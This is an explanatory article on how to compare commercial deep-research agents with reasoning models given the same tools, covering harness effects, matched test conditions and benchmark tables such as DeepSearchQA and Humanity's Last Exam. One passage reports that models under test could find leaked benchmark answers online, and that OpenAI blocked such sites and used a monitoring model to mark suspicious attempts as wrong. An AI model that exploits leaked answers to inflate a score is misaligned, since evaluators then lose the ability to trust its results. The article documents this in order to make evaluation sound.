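# Comparing commercial deep-research agents with reasoning models given the same tools

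## What is being compared

A deep-research product is a finished commercial service that plans an inquiry, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a cited answer or report without further help. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity have launched one each. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and it can also search the web if given the tools. Evaluators often run both on the same questions, report the scores in one table and draw conclusions about which model is more capable.

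A table that lists deep-research agents alongside reasoning models compares different kinds of things. Google's developer manual, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes the product as "an agent, not just a model". An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness or, in many papers, the scaffold. The harness includes the model's instructions, its tools, the loop that calls it repeatedly, its memory handling and its stopping rule. A product's score depends on both the model and the harness, and on much else.

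### One question, followed through both

*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "deep research" for questions that require many pieces of information and real reasoning to find, process or combine them. It proposes a rough threshold of ten minutes of an ideal human expert's time. The paper gives this example: find all Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women, with a running time of 80 to 95 minutes. Without the running time, it notes, the question may be easy, because somebody may already have put that list on a web page. Adding the running time means a researcher has to gather candidates and check each one.

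Suppose a user types this question into ChatGPT's deep research. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the product may first ask clarifying questions. A sensible one here would be whether an Oscar in any category counts, since *Laura* (1944), an 88-minute adaptation of a Vera Caspary novel, won only for its cinematography. ChatGPT then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. The plan might be to list the winners in every category, find the ones based on books, and check their authors and running times.

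After that the system works alone, unless the user interrupts. The survey *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Question developing means turning each subgoal of the plan into search queries. In the survey's formal account, the queries depend on the plan, the current subgoal and the evidence gathered so far, so a page that reveals a forgotten award category changes what the system looks for next. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) estimated that the search and the writing took between 5 and 30 minutes at launch. The user gets a report with citations, perhaps with a table of films and a paragraph on the doubtful cases.

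The alternative is to give the same question to a reasoning model with a search tool. The usual simple harness is a ReAct loop, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it answers. Nobody approves a plan, but the model may write one for itself, or it may find a page of Oscar-winning adaptations, keep the titles that fit and stop after six queries. It returns a short list, possibly with links. These steps are of the same kind as the product's, and a strong model with generous limits might take just as many. However, the model hasn't been asked for a report, and its developer may or may not have trained it on long searches.

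People disagree about whether the missing report matters. Vendors advertise the report, but Java and colleagues argue that broad, reasoning-heavy search defines the task and that writing up the findings is a separate job. They therefore grade a list of claims using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) and recall (the share of all right answers that the system gives). If 20 films qualify and a system names 16, of which 12 are right, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 about 0.67. In their stricter version, a correct film scores zero if every supporting detail is wrong. On their 100 tasks, OpenAI's product had the highest average F1, at 0.55.

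Other evaluators grade the whole report, often with a judge model (a language model that grades answers or reports). Grading the whole report probably favours the product, since its harness prompts the model to write a report and the ReAct loop above does not.

### The products and the models inside them

Google was the first to announce a deep-research feature, on 11 December 2024, in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024). Subscribers reached it through a menu entry called "Gemini 1.5 Pro with Deep Research". OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 and Perplexity on 14 February. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, judged that the three did "effectively the same thing", which was to take a task, collect information from many websites over several minutes and turn it into a report. Java and colleagues note that Microsoft also built OpenAI's deep-research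 model into its own Copilot agent, so two companies' products soon used the same model.

The products looked similar to users, but their makers described different designs. Google presented a new agentic system built around a general model that it already offered separately. OpenAI trained the weights of a version of its reasoning model o3 on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the result as an early version of o3 optimized for web browsing.

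"The underlying model" of that product can therefore mean either the browsing-trained weights or the general o3, which OpenAI had not yet released in February 2025. OpenAI's API later offered both o3, in a version dated 16 April 2025, and o3-deep-research, in a version dated 26 June 2025. Evaluators could then test either one outside ChatGPT, but OpenAI is retiring both in 2026. Its page of retired models gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for o3 and classes o3-deep-research as a specialized variant of a generally available model. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists the o3 and o4-mini deep-research models among the 2026 shutdowns.

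ChatGPT's deep research moved from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. At the end of 2026, OpenAI says only that deep research uses "the latest models", though users can pick a legacy one. This leaves some doubt about which model it runs on, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 9 September 2026, deep research has also run in ChatGPT Work and Codex, where it can produce a presentation or a spreadsheet, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

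Google now sells developers two versions, Deep Research for speed and Deep Research Max for thoroughness. Both ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro when Haas and Tadepalli (2026) announced them in April in *Deep Research Max*. They replaced a December 2025 agent that used Gemini 3 Pro (SiliconANGLE, *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026), which Google (2026) scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The current manual gives the agents' model only as "Gemini", but its sample code for follow-up questions calls a Gemini 4 model. An old score for "Gemini Deep Research" or "ChatGPT deep research" may therefore describe a system that can no longer be run.

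### Three arrangements

Studies test these systems in three arrangements, and much turns on who controls what in each.

An evaluator can use the product as a customer would, by typing the question into ChatGPT or calling Google's agent. The company then controls nearly everything, sometimes including which model is used. From April 2025, for example, OpenAI automatically switched ChatGPT users who had used up their monthly allowance for full deep research to a lighter version based on o4-mini, so a long benchmark run could have included answers from two models.

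With native search, the evaluator calls a model directly and turns on the web search that the model's provider runs inside its service. The evaluator writes the prompt and can set some limits, but the model's provider chooses the search provider (the company or index that returns results for an agent's queries) and decides how much of each page the model sees.

The evaluator can also build the harness. The simplest option is a ReAct loop. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) also describes a two-layer design in which a manager agent hands subproblems to search agents. With an outside harness, an evaluator can compare models from different companies under matched tool access, meaning that every system has the same tools, can reach the same documents and works under the same limits. The strictest version replaces the live web with a frozen corpus,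 a fixed set of stored documents that all systems search. However, a model may do worse in an outside harness than in the one its developer trained it to use, so equal conditions may not suit every model equally well.

### What a score depends on

One can write the result of any such test as a function:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{model, harness, tools, search provider, budget, prompt, date, grader})$$

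The budget is how much a system may use on one task, measured in turns, tokens, tool calls, time or money. Google estimates about 80 searches and $1 to $3 for a typical Deep Research task, and up to 160 searches and $3 to $7 for a demanding one on Max, with a ceiling of 60 minutes. Allowing more attempts can raise scores. On GAIA, a public benchmark of real-world questions that require browsing and tool use, OpenAI reported that deep research averaged 67.36 with one attempt per question and 72.57 with a consensus over 64 attempts by the same model.

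The date matters because companies replace product versions and the web itself changes. Evaluators face a particular problem when benchmark questions and answers leak onto the web, where a system under test can find them. This is called search-time contamination. OpenAI found GAIA's answers widely available online and blocked several websites before its test. A rival that ran GAIA without the same blocks could have used sites that OpenAI's system couldn't reach.

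A difference between two scores isolates the effect of the model only if the other seven arguments stay fixed. They did not in OpenAI's launch table for deep research. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across more than 100 subjects, deep research scored 26.6% and the reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 13.0%. Deep research had browsing and a Python tool, but the table lists neither for any other model, and o3-mini took only the text questions. OpenAI labelled these differences. The 13.6-point gap combines the effects of better weights, extra tools and a somewhat different exam, which the two scores alone cannot separate.

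Comparing two models with everything else held fixed shows only how they differ in one particular harness, and their order might reverse in another. So "more capable" here means more capable under the tested conditions, which is a useful finding if those conditions resemble the ones the reader cares about.

### Which product, which model, which harness

For a buyer choosing between products, the bundle is the right thing to test, because the buyer will never run the model without its harness. Any advantage from better software or a better search index therefore counts, as do price and waiting time.

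A researcher who tracks AI progress, or a government office worried about it, wants to know which model is more capable, and so needs to test the models under conditions that are as equal as possible. An engineer may instead want to know what the harness adds, which requires testing one model in several harnesses.

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which covers AI agents in general, Kapoor and colleagues distinguished model evaluation, a scientific question for researchers, from downstream evaluation, which helps someone decide what to use in practice. They argued that the practical decision requires actual costs in dollars.

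Suppose a study tests Product P, which runs on model X, against model Y with native search. The first column gives the scores the study publishes, and the other columns give two results it might have found if it had also run X and Y in a common harness with matched tool access. All scores are invented and out of 100.

| System in the study | Published score | Its model in a common harness, case 1 | Its model in a common harness, case 2 |
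|---|---|---|---|
| Product P (model X) | 62 | 55 | 46 |
| Model Y with native search | 54 | 48 | 53 |

A buyer who cares only about right answers, and whose questions resemble the test, picks Product P in either case. The published scores are identical in both cases, yet model X leads model Y by 7 points in case 1 and trails it by 7 in case 2. The published scores don't determine the value of P's own surroundings either, which add 7 points over the common harness in case 1 and 16 in case 2.

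A harness can make up for a large difference in model size. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* introduces DOLORES, a harness that works out a new way of splitting up each task. In more than half of the settings, an 8-billion-parameter model in DOLORES beat every other tested harness running a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. These models are small, and the largest commercial ones may gain less.

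Finding out which case holds requires running X in the common harness, but X may not be available. For example, OpenAI's browsing-trained weights were not available when its product launched. An evaluator who uses the general version of such a model instead changes both the weights and the harness, and may credit the harness with gains that came from the extra training.

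## Product documentation and test protocols: which prompts and tools can be made equal

An evaluator who cannot run a product's model in a common harness can still make many of the other test conditions equal. The number depends on whether the test runs in the consumer product, through the company's API (the interface developers' programs use to call its models), or in the evaluator's own harness.

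The table lists twelve conditions, with OpenAI as the example. The ChatGPT column is based on the help page for deep research, and "no" in that column means OpenAI describes no such setting. The API column is based mostly on the current web-search guide for developers, in which OpenAI recommends the general model GPT-6.2 Astra, at its "high" or "xhigh" reasoning setting, for multi-step research.

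| Can the evaluator set it? | Deep research in ChatGPT | OpenAI model with native search, through the API | Evaluator's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System instructions | No | Can add instructions | Yes |
| Clarifying questions | Can only prepare the replies | No separate step unless the evaluator adds one | Yes |
| Prompt rewriting | No, but can edit the research plan | No separate step unless the evaluator adds one | Yes |
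| Output format | On request, within a cited report | On request | Yes |
| Search provider | No | Not while using native search | Yes |
| Page and PDF reading | No | Partly: a low, medium or high amount of search text | Yes, as well as the evaluator's software can read them |
| Code execution | No | Yes, as an optional tool | Yes |
| Blocked sites | Only through a list of allowed sites | Up to 100 blocked or 100 allowed domains | Yes |
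| Reasoning effort | No | Yes | Yes, if the model offers the setting |
| Turn and token limits | No | Partly: a cap on tool calls, and a standard or unlimited amount of search text | Yes, within the model's own limits |
| Product version | Latest model or an older one | A named model, until OpenAI retires it | Harness yes, model only if its weights are downloadable |

Some API defaults could put the reasoning model at a disadvantage. Searching is optional by default, so the model may answer from memory a question that the product would research, unless the evaluator makes search compulsory. The search tool also has a default cap on the text it returns. OpenAI suggests lifting that cap for "high-effort research or evaluation runs" that need to inspect many pages. Even then, the search tool works within a window of 128,000 tokens, regardless of the size of the model's context window.

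Site blocking also differs between the two systems. ChatGPT users can restrict research to sites they name, but the help page doesn't describe a way to exclude a site. To keep both systems off a site that holds leaked answers, an evaluator could give them the same list of allowed sites and leave that one out. But the list would do part of the search for them, since finding the right site is often a large part of the task.

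Google's agent gives an evaluator more control than ChatGPT but less than a bare model. Developers call it by a dated name, such as "deep-research-preview-04-2026", which makes the version easier to record than in ChatGPT. They can also turn on collaborative planning, in which the agent returns a plan for the user to revise and approve. Otherwise it starts work at once, according to the Japanese edition of Google's manual, *Gemini Deep Research エージェント*. An evaluator can therefore remove the planning conversation from Google's product, whereas ChatGPT's help page presents the plan as a normal step.

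For Anthropic's models, the *Web Search* page of ZenMux, a third-party service, lists an Anthropic-compatible tool with settings for allowed domains, blocked domains and "max_uses", which appears to cap the number of searches. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own documentation, but it suggests that an evaluator could block the same sites for Claude and for an OpenAI model, at least through their APIs.

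### Clarifying and rewriting

OpenAI's API guide to deep research still describes a three-step process in ChatGPT. First, an intermediate model, such as GPT-4.1, asks the user about goals and constraints. Next, an intermediate model turns the request and the replies into a more detailed prompt. The deep-research model then works from that prompt. The API omits the first two steps, and OpenAI says the model there "simply starts researching based on the input it receives".

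The guide still covers o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, which OpenAI shut down in the API on 23 July 2026, three months after announcing their retirement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the substitute for both. A developer who makes this switch is running a reasoning model with native search, so OpenAI's API no longer offers a separately trained deep-research model to test.

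It is less clear whether ChatGPT still rewrites prompts. The help page still mentions clarifying questions but not rewriting. It seems safest to assume that ChatGPT still expands prompts to some extent, because the research plan is a longer version of the request.

In its published sample instructions for the rewriting step, OpenAI tells the model to keep every detail the user gave, mark necessary but unstated details as open, ask for tables where they would help, specify headings and name the kinds of sources to prefer. A model following these instructions would probably rewrite the previous section's question about Oscar-winning films to state that any award category counts and to ask for a table of films, authors and running times.

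If an evaluator types the same one-line question into ChatGPT and into a ReAct loop, the model inside ChatGPT may start from half a page of instructions, while the model in the loop starts from one line. The model in the loop might then miss films simply because it took "Oscar-winning" to mean Best Picture.

### Replacing the web with a fixed set of documents

A frozen corpus would equalize several of these conditions at once, and OpenAI's deep-research API allowed one. A request had to include at least one data source, which could be web search, file search over uploaded documents, or a remote server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An evaluator could therefore leave out web search and attach a corpus instead.

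The server had to offer a search function, which took a query and returned results, and a fetch function, which took a result's identifier and returned the document. The deep-research models did not support other custom tools, and OpenAI advised developers who needed them to use the general o3. Evaluators could therefore give the browsing-trained model the same documents as the models it was compared with, but they could not add other tools, such as one for following citations.

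Google also lets developers supply documents directly to its agent and connect tools through MCP servers. Schmid's *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API* lists the agent's tools as Google Search, URL Context (which reads given web pages), code execution, MCP and file search. If Google Search stays on alongside a supplied corpus, the agent can find an answer that a rival confined to the corpus could not, so the evaluator needs to turn search off or check which sources the agent used.

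ChatGPT also accepts uploaded files, but by default it searches the public web as well. An API or an outside harness would be better for a strict test on fixed documents.

### Identical prompts and equally suitable prompts

Two prompts are identical if they contain the same words. They are equally suitable if each gives its system the same information and requirements in a form that the system handles well, and if equal effort has gone into improving each one. Which standard is fair depends on the question being studied, though evaluators often treat identical wording as the obvious choice.

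Identical prompts are appropriate when the comparison is meant to help someone choose a product. A buyer will type a short, slightly vague request, and if ChatGPT asks a sensible question or drafts a better prompt, that help is part of what the buyer pays for. Giving the rival model a carefully engineered prompt would credit it with work that the buyer would have to do.

For a researcher comparing models, the same test may be unfair to the model without the helper, because its score would partly measure how well it interprets vague requests. Equally suitable prompts remove most of that handicap, but writing them depends on the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator who knows one system well will write better prompts for it, and nobody can prove that a prompt is the best available. The usual safeguards are to tune each prompt on separate practice questions, spend the same time on each system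 and publish the tuning results.

A useful compromise is to send both systems one fully specified prompt. For the film question it might read:

> Find every film that won a competitive Academy Award in any category, was adapted from a book by a woman (co-authors count), and ran for 80 to 95 minutes on its first release. Return a table giving the award, the book, its author, the running time and a link for each film.

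A detailed prompt leaves little for a clarifying or rewriting step to add. OpenAI tells API users that neither step is necessary if the prompt is detailed enough. However, such prompts make the test less realistic, because few customers write them.

Running both a short and a fully specified version of each prompt would show how much the wording matters. In an invented example, the product scores 60 on the short prompts and 62 on the full ones, while the reasoning model scores 48 and 59. The product's lead shrinks from 12 points to 3, so most of its lead on short prompts would come from handling vague requests better. That matters to the buyer but is weak evidence of which model is the better researcher.

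### How three papers matched their conditions

The same problem arises in research papers, whose protocols match some conditions and leave others unequal.

In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave every system the abstract of a recent academic paper and asked it to write the paper's related-work section. They scored the results with the same seven automated measures. The main set had 63 papers, from April to June 2025. Asking every system for the same kind of document removes the advantage that products have when whole reports are graded.

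DeepScholar-Bench gave the systems the same task and measures, and nearly held the model constant too. It ran o3 in a search agent and in DeepScholar-ref, its own open-source pipeline, and compared both with OpenAI's o3-based deep research, which OpenAI had trained further on browsing. The ranking depended on the measure. OpenAI's product covered essential facts better than many of the others, but DeepScholar-ref scored up to 6.3 times as high on whether the citations supported the text.

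*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests agents on AI research rather than web search, but parts of its protocol would carry over to web search. The researchers gave agents the same starting code, task description and grader, in a sandbox (an isolated software environment) that already contained the basic libraries, because a missing library could have looked like poor research ability. They also checked that the starting code ran and gave no hint of the solution. Any harness can enter if it respects the stated limits, which on one task were 12 hours and $10.

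They tuned their own harness on three development tasks that were not part of the test. Making prompts equally suitable requires this separation. Their comparison with commercial harnesses is less controlled. They ran GPT-5 in their own harness, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex. Because the model changed along with the harness, the results cannot show which harness is best.

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what went unmatched. It introduces Sieve, a search method that lets an agent filter pages by exact conditions, such as a word in the title or a range of dates, and then read only selected sections. The paper compares Sieve with more conventional methods on three frozen corpora, the largest being the 100,195 web pages of the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. In the main comparison, every agent used the same 30-billion-parameter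 model in the same ReAct loop and could take up to 100 steps. Each search returned at most five results, and each page or section visit returned at most 12,000 tokens.

That is far stricter than any comparison involving ChatGPT could be, but the conditions still differed. Agents using Sieve received a manual on how to write queries, unlike those using the conventional methods. The closest control, Search–Fetch, shared Sieve's ranking and section reading but lacked its exact filters. Wang and colleagues describe those filters as the only difference between the two, but according to their appendix, Search–Fetch agents also lacked the manual.

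The manual may well have affected the scores by itself. Its instructions for the two Wikipedia-based test sets were to give the shortest possible answer, copied word for word from the source. Answers on those sets counted as right only if they matched the reference answer exactly, so this advice could raise a score without improving the search. The advice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because on BrowseComp-Plus, where a judge model graded the answers, Sieve still beat the control by 2.3 to 4.5 points, depending on the ranking method.

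Another rival, direct corpus interaction, has the agent search the raw files with ordinary computer commands. Its inventors gave it a five-step search strategy and up to 300 turns. Wang and colleagues left out the strategy, to match the other conditions without manuals, and allowed 100 steps. They acknowledge that both choices may have hurt its performance. Treating it the same as the others was arguably unfair, because the method needs more steps to find its first useful page. On BrowseComp-Plus it scored 22.2%, against Sieve's 37.2%. The step limit probably explains only part of that gap, because the method averaged about 54 model calls per question, well below the limit. It could still have cut short the hardest searches.

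Two further differences arose during the experiments. Partway through, Wang and colleagues began asking each agent for its final answer once it had filled 90% of its context window, so only later runs had this protection. They also developed a way to recover answers from agents that ran out of steps before giving one, which worked in about 93% of the cases they tried. On the Wikipedia sets, they applied it to the conventional Search–Visit baselines but not to Sieve, a difference that would, if anything, have favoured the baselines.

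### A protocol for one product and one model

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare deep research in ChatGPT with GPT-6.2 Astra using OpenAI's native search. The task is to answer questions like the one about films, each with a known and complete list of right answers. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. Write 60 new questions, so that no answers are already online, and set ten aside for practice. Prepare a short and a fully specified version of each, and send both versions to both systems in the same words.
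2. In ChatGPT, use an account with no connected apps, since deep research can draw on eligible apps automatically. Choose the latest model and leave the whole web open. Answer clarifying questions from a prepared sheet, reply "no preference" to anything it does not cover, and accept the research plan unedited.
3. In the API, set reasoning effort to "xhigh", make search compulsory, lift the cap on returned text and turn on code execution. Spend one working day improving the added instructions on the ten practice questions, then freeze them.
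4. Run both systems on each question on the same day, three times each, and save the answers, sources, times and costs. Watch ChatGPT's usage counter, because 50 questions in two versions make 300 deep-research tasks.
5. Copy the answers from each response into a plain list before grading, so that the grader cannot tell which system wrote it. Score the lists with F1.

The user prompts, the dates and the grading are now equal, and both systems can search the open web. Much else is not:

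- **Model:** The evaluator cannot be sure that ChatGPT's deep research also runs on GPT-6.2 Astra.
- **Instructions and rewriting:** OpenAI writes ChatGPT's system instructions and may expand the prompt, while the evaluator writes the instructions for the API.
- **Effort and limits:** ChatGPT's reasoning effort and stopping rule are hidden. "Xhigh" with unlimited search text could be more generous than the product's settings or less.
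- **Search and tools:** OpenAI may use the same search index and page reader for both, but neither guide confirms it, and the evaluator cannot check that the product has the same code tools.

An extra run could narrow down the second item. The evaluator would expand each short question with OpenAI's published rewriting instructions and send the result to GPT-6.2 Astra through the API. If the model then did nearly as well as ChatGPT, prompt rewriting would be a likely source of the product's lead. If it still did much worse, the evaluator would have to consider the remaining differences, most of which only OpenAI can change.

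## League tables that rank products beside reasoning models

Few published league tables match as many conditions as that protocol would. Most list a company's product beside models from several companies, give each a single score, and include little or no information about the tools and time each system had.

### OpenAI's tables from early 2025

In OpenAI's launch table, deep research was the only system with tools, and it scored 13.6 points higher than o3-mini on Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek-R1 (9.4%), o1 (9.1%) and GPT-4o (3.3%) scored lower than o3-mini.

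A better comparison became possible ten weeks later, when OpenAI (2025) released the general o3. On the same exam, o3 scored 20.32% without tools and 24.90% with browsing and Python. With these two scores in between, the lead breaks down as follows:

| System | Score (%) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high setting, no tools | 13.0 | |
| o3, no tools | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| o3, browsing and Python | 24.9 | 4.6 |
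| Deep research, browsing and Python | 26.6 | 1.7 |

More than half of the lead came from a stronger model and about a third from the tools. That leaves 1.7 points for everything specific to the product, including its browsing training and harness. Chance alone could produce a gap of roughly that size on an exam of about 3,000 questions.

This breakdown is rough. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so if the finished o3 was a better general model, the browsing training added more than 1.7 points. But that figure could also be too high, because OpenAI may have guarded less against leaked answers when it tested deep research. For o3, it blocked sites where it had seen models find answers, and it marked as wrong any attempt that a monitoring model judged suspicious. Its launch post for deep research mentions blocking only for GAIA. If the exam run had no such checks, deep research may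 have got credit for a few answers it found online.

OpenAI also warned that developers might not be able to reproduce o3's browsing scores, because ChatGPT and the API used different search backends. A test in April 2025 that compared deep research in ChatGPT with a model in the API would therefore have compared different search backends too.

The same month, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The benchmark suits deep research because OpenAI had trained the product's model on hard browsing tasks, but the way the questions were selected puts OpenAI's systems at a disadvantage. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's creators confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of deep research could not solve the questions. Removing the questions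 that a system can answer lowers its score and probably the scores of closely related systems. It affects models from Google or Anthropic much less, since they are likely to make mistakes on different questions.

BrowseComp also runs on the live web. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, objected that this makes scores depend on search services that change and that outsiders cannot inspect. Comparing scores from different companies' announcements makes the problem worse. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, reported 59.2% for Google's product in December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had run that general model with search, page reading, code and up to 10 million tokens per question. Anthropic later corrected the score slightly, to 83.73%. The reasoning model scored more than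 24 points higher than the product, but Anthropic used its own harness and a very large token budget, and nobody knows what Google's agent would have scored with the same.

### DeepSearchQA

Google's *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to rank products against reasoning models. It has 900 prompts in 17 fields, and most of them call for a complete list. For example, one prompt is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023. Tying prompts to a date or a fixed source keeps the right answer from changing. Three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the reference answer, and the team then settled disagreements and dropped ambiguous prompts.

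A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares a system's answers with the reference list, and the benchmark's F1 score is the average over all prompts. Gupta and colleagues also count how often a response is fully correct, with nothing missing or extra, and how often it is fully incorrect, with no correct items. If the reference list has five countries and a system returns four of them plus one wrong one, the response scores 0.8 on F1 but doesn't count as fully correct.

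| System | Type | F1 | Fully correct (%) | Fully incorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | Product | 81.90 | 66.09 | 9.95 |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | Model | 78.98 | 65.18 | 14.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Model | 76.86 | 56.56 | 12.78 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Model | 73.24 | 59.41 | 19.91 |
| o3 Deep Research | Product | 66.45 | 44.24 | 20.09 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Product | 61.76 | 40.36 | 24.19 |
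| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Model | 42.99 | 25.92 | 45.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Model | 40.20 | 24.01 | 50.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 27.85 | 16.04 | 64.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Model | 22.24 | 12.78 | 71.00 |

Google's product comes first on both main measures, but it leads GPT-5 Pro by only 0.9 points in fully correct answers, and Gupta and colleagues call the two rates statistically comparable. Its clearer advantage is that fewer of its answers were entirely wrong. Further down, the order depends on the measure. GPT-5 beats Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 2.9 points on fully correct answers but trails it by 3.6 on F1. Because F1 gives partial credit, a system that often gets most of a list can rank higher on it than one that completes more lists but fails badly on the rest.

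The table's caption says that Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, evaluated the systems independently, but the paper's list of contributions says that three of its authors ran all the reported experiments. Whoever ran them, the evaluation was not fully independent, because Google wrote the test, supplied the judge and entered the winning product. The judge only matches items against a list, which leaves less room for favouritism than grading a report does.

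### Did the products beat their counterparts?

Gupta and colleagues conclude from this table that "Deep Research Agents outperform their standalone reasoning model counterparts". They take this as confirmation that a complete answer requires both a strong model and an agent's iterative loop.

Testing that claim requires comparing each product with the model inside it. The table includes three products but omits the general o3 and o4-mini, so only the Gemini product can be compared this way. Haas and Basu Mallick confirm that Google's agent used Gemini 3 Pro, and the agent beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 5.0 points on F1 and 9.5 points on fully correct answers. The second gap is about twice the margin that chance would explain. This is good evidence that Google's package added something, but weaker evidence that the loop did, because Haas and Basu Mallick also describe reinforcement learning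 for search and special training to reduce hallucinations. The two systems may therefore differ in their weights.

But the rest of the table favors reasoning models. GPT-5 outscored o3 Deep Research by 6.8 points on F1 and 15.2 on fully correct answers, and GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat o3 Deep Research by more on F1. GPT-5 came out later than o3, so OpenAI's browsing training may still have helped, but a newer general model can make up for whatever an older product gains from training and software. A buyer who followed the paper's conclusion and picked any product over any reasoning model would sometimes have chosen the worse system.

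The paper doesn't list the tools that each "standalone" model had, and its appendix contains only the judge's prompt. GPT-5 Pro presumably had web search, since a model probably couldn't complete 65% of these lists from memory. One of the paper's examples of failure suggests that it may not have had a tool for reading spreadsheets. Asked about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that supposedly held all the data, replied that it couldn't open Excel files "directly in this chat", and stopped. Google's agent found the same data, went on to other sources and got part of the answer.

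Gupta and colleagues classify this failure as a tool limitation. That seems right, but it complicates their conclusion, because GPT-5 Pro might have been able to read the file with a Python tool. At least one of its failures may therefore reflect the test setup. And if GPT-5 Pro was already searching, reading and searching again, it was also running in an agent's loop, so the table compares one harness with another.

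Whoever runs DeepSearchQA chooses which search tools, if any, the model gets. The version in EvalScope, a third-party evaluation toolkit, specifies no search provider. By default, it gives the model up to 30 steps and no external search tools. Two laboratories could both report a score for "GPT-5 on DeepSearchQA" even if only one let the model search the web.

### The Claude scores

The Claude scores are the strangest in the table. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable public model when Google released the benchmark's code and data, yet it finished below Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, and got nothing right on half of the prompts. Gupta and colleagues attribute Gemini 2.5 Flash's poor results to a "reasoning threshold", below which a model follows entirely wrong search paths. That can hardly fully explain Opus 4.5's results, and a weak or missing search tool seems a more likely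 cause.

Anthropic's tests point in the same direction, though they used a newer model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 reached an F1 score of 91.3 on DeepSearchQA at maximum reasoning effort, with the same tools and token limit as in its BrowseComp tests, and 92.5 with subagents. The change of model is unlikely to account for a rise of 51 points, since Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 on BrowseComp at the same average number of tokens. If the difference on DeepSearchQA were similar, Opus 4.5 would have scored around 71 in Anthropic's harness.

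Wizwand's compiled leaderboard, *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA*, lists Opus 4.5 at 80, twice its score in Google's paper. This is weak evidence, because the leaderboard also lists GPT-5 at its high setting with a score of 79, which the paper reports for GPT-5 Pro. But even a score of 70 would move Opus 4.5 from eighth place to fifth.

Opus 4.6's score also depends heavily on its configuration. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* describes a test of the model with web search and no other tools. Secondary accounts put its F1 in that test at 69.8, rising to 77.3 when the model could write code to filter the results before reading them. The model's score differed by more than 21 points between plain search and Anthropic's full single-agent setup, compared with a 15-point gap between Google's product and o3 Deep Research.

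Anthropic's chart is biased in Claude's favor, whereas Claude probably had too little help in Google's table. The chart compares Claude's score, from a harness that Anthropic built and tuned, with Kaggle's scores for the Gemini and GPT models, which had less help. Anthropic states this under the chart, but a reader who sees only the bars would take them for a like-for-like ranking.

Scores have kept rising since then, and in June 2026 LLM Stats listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931. Some later runs, such as OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA*, are easier to interpret because they keep the model fixed and vary only the search engine.

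### What repeated attempts do to the gaps

Gupta and colleagues also tested giving a system several attempts at each prompt. The share of fully correct answers was 67.18% with one attempt, 74.51% with two, 81.72% with four and 85.71% with eight. Haas and Basu Mallick describe the matching test of Google's agent as a comparison of pass@8 with pass@1 on a subset of 200 prompts. Pass@8 counts a prompt as solved if any of the eight attempts is right.

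A user can't get that gain without knowing which attempt to trust, so the 85.71% is an upper limit, reached only if a system always picks its best answer. Taking the most common answer doesn't require that knowledge, but when OpenAI did this on GAIA with 64 attempts, the score rose by only about five points. Still, a system that makes several attempts internally and chooses well among them could gain more than the few points that separate the top systems here. The paper does not report how many internal attempts any of them made.

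The same figures give an idea of how much a score would change if somebody simply ran the test again. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the agent gets prompt $i$ fully right in one attempt. The average of $p_i$ is the one-attempt score, and the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p_i)^2$. Subtracting the first average from the second gives

$$\text{pass@2}-\text{pass@1}=\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}=0.7451-0.6718=0.0733$$

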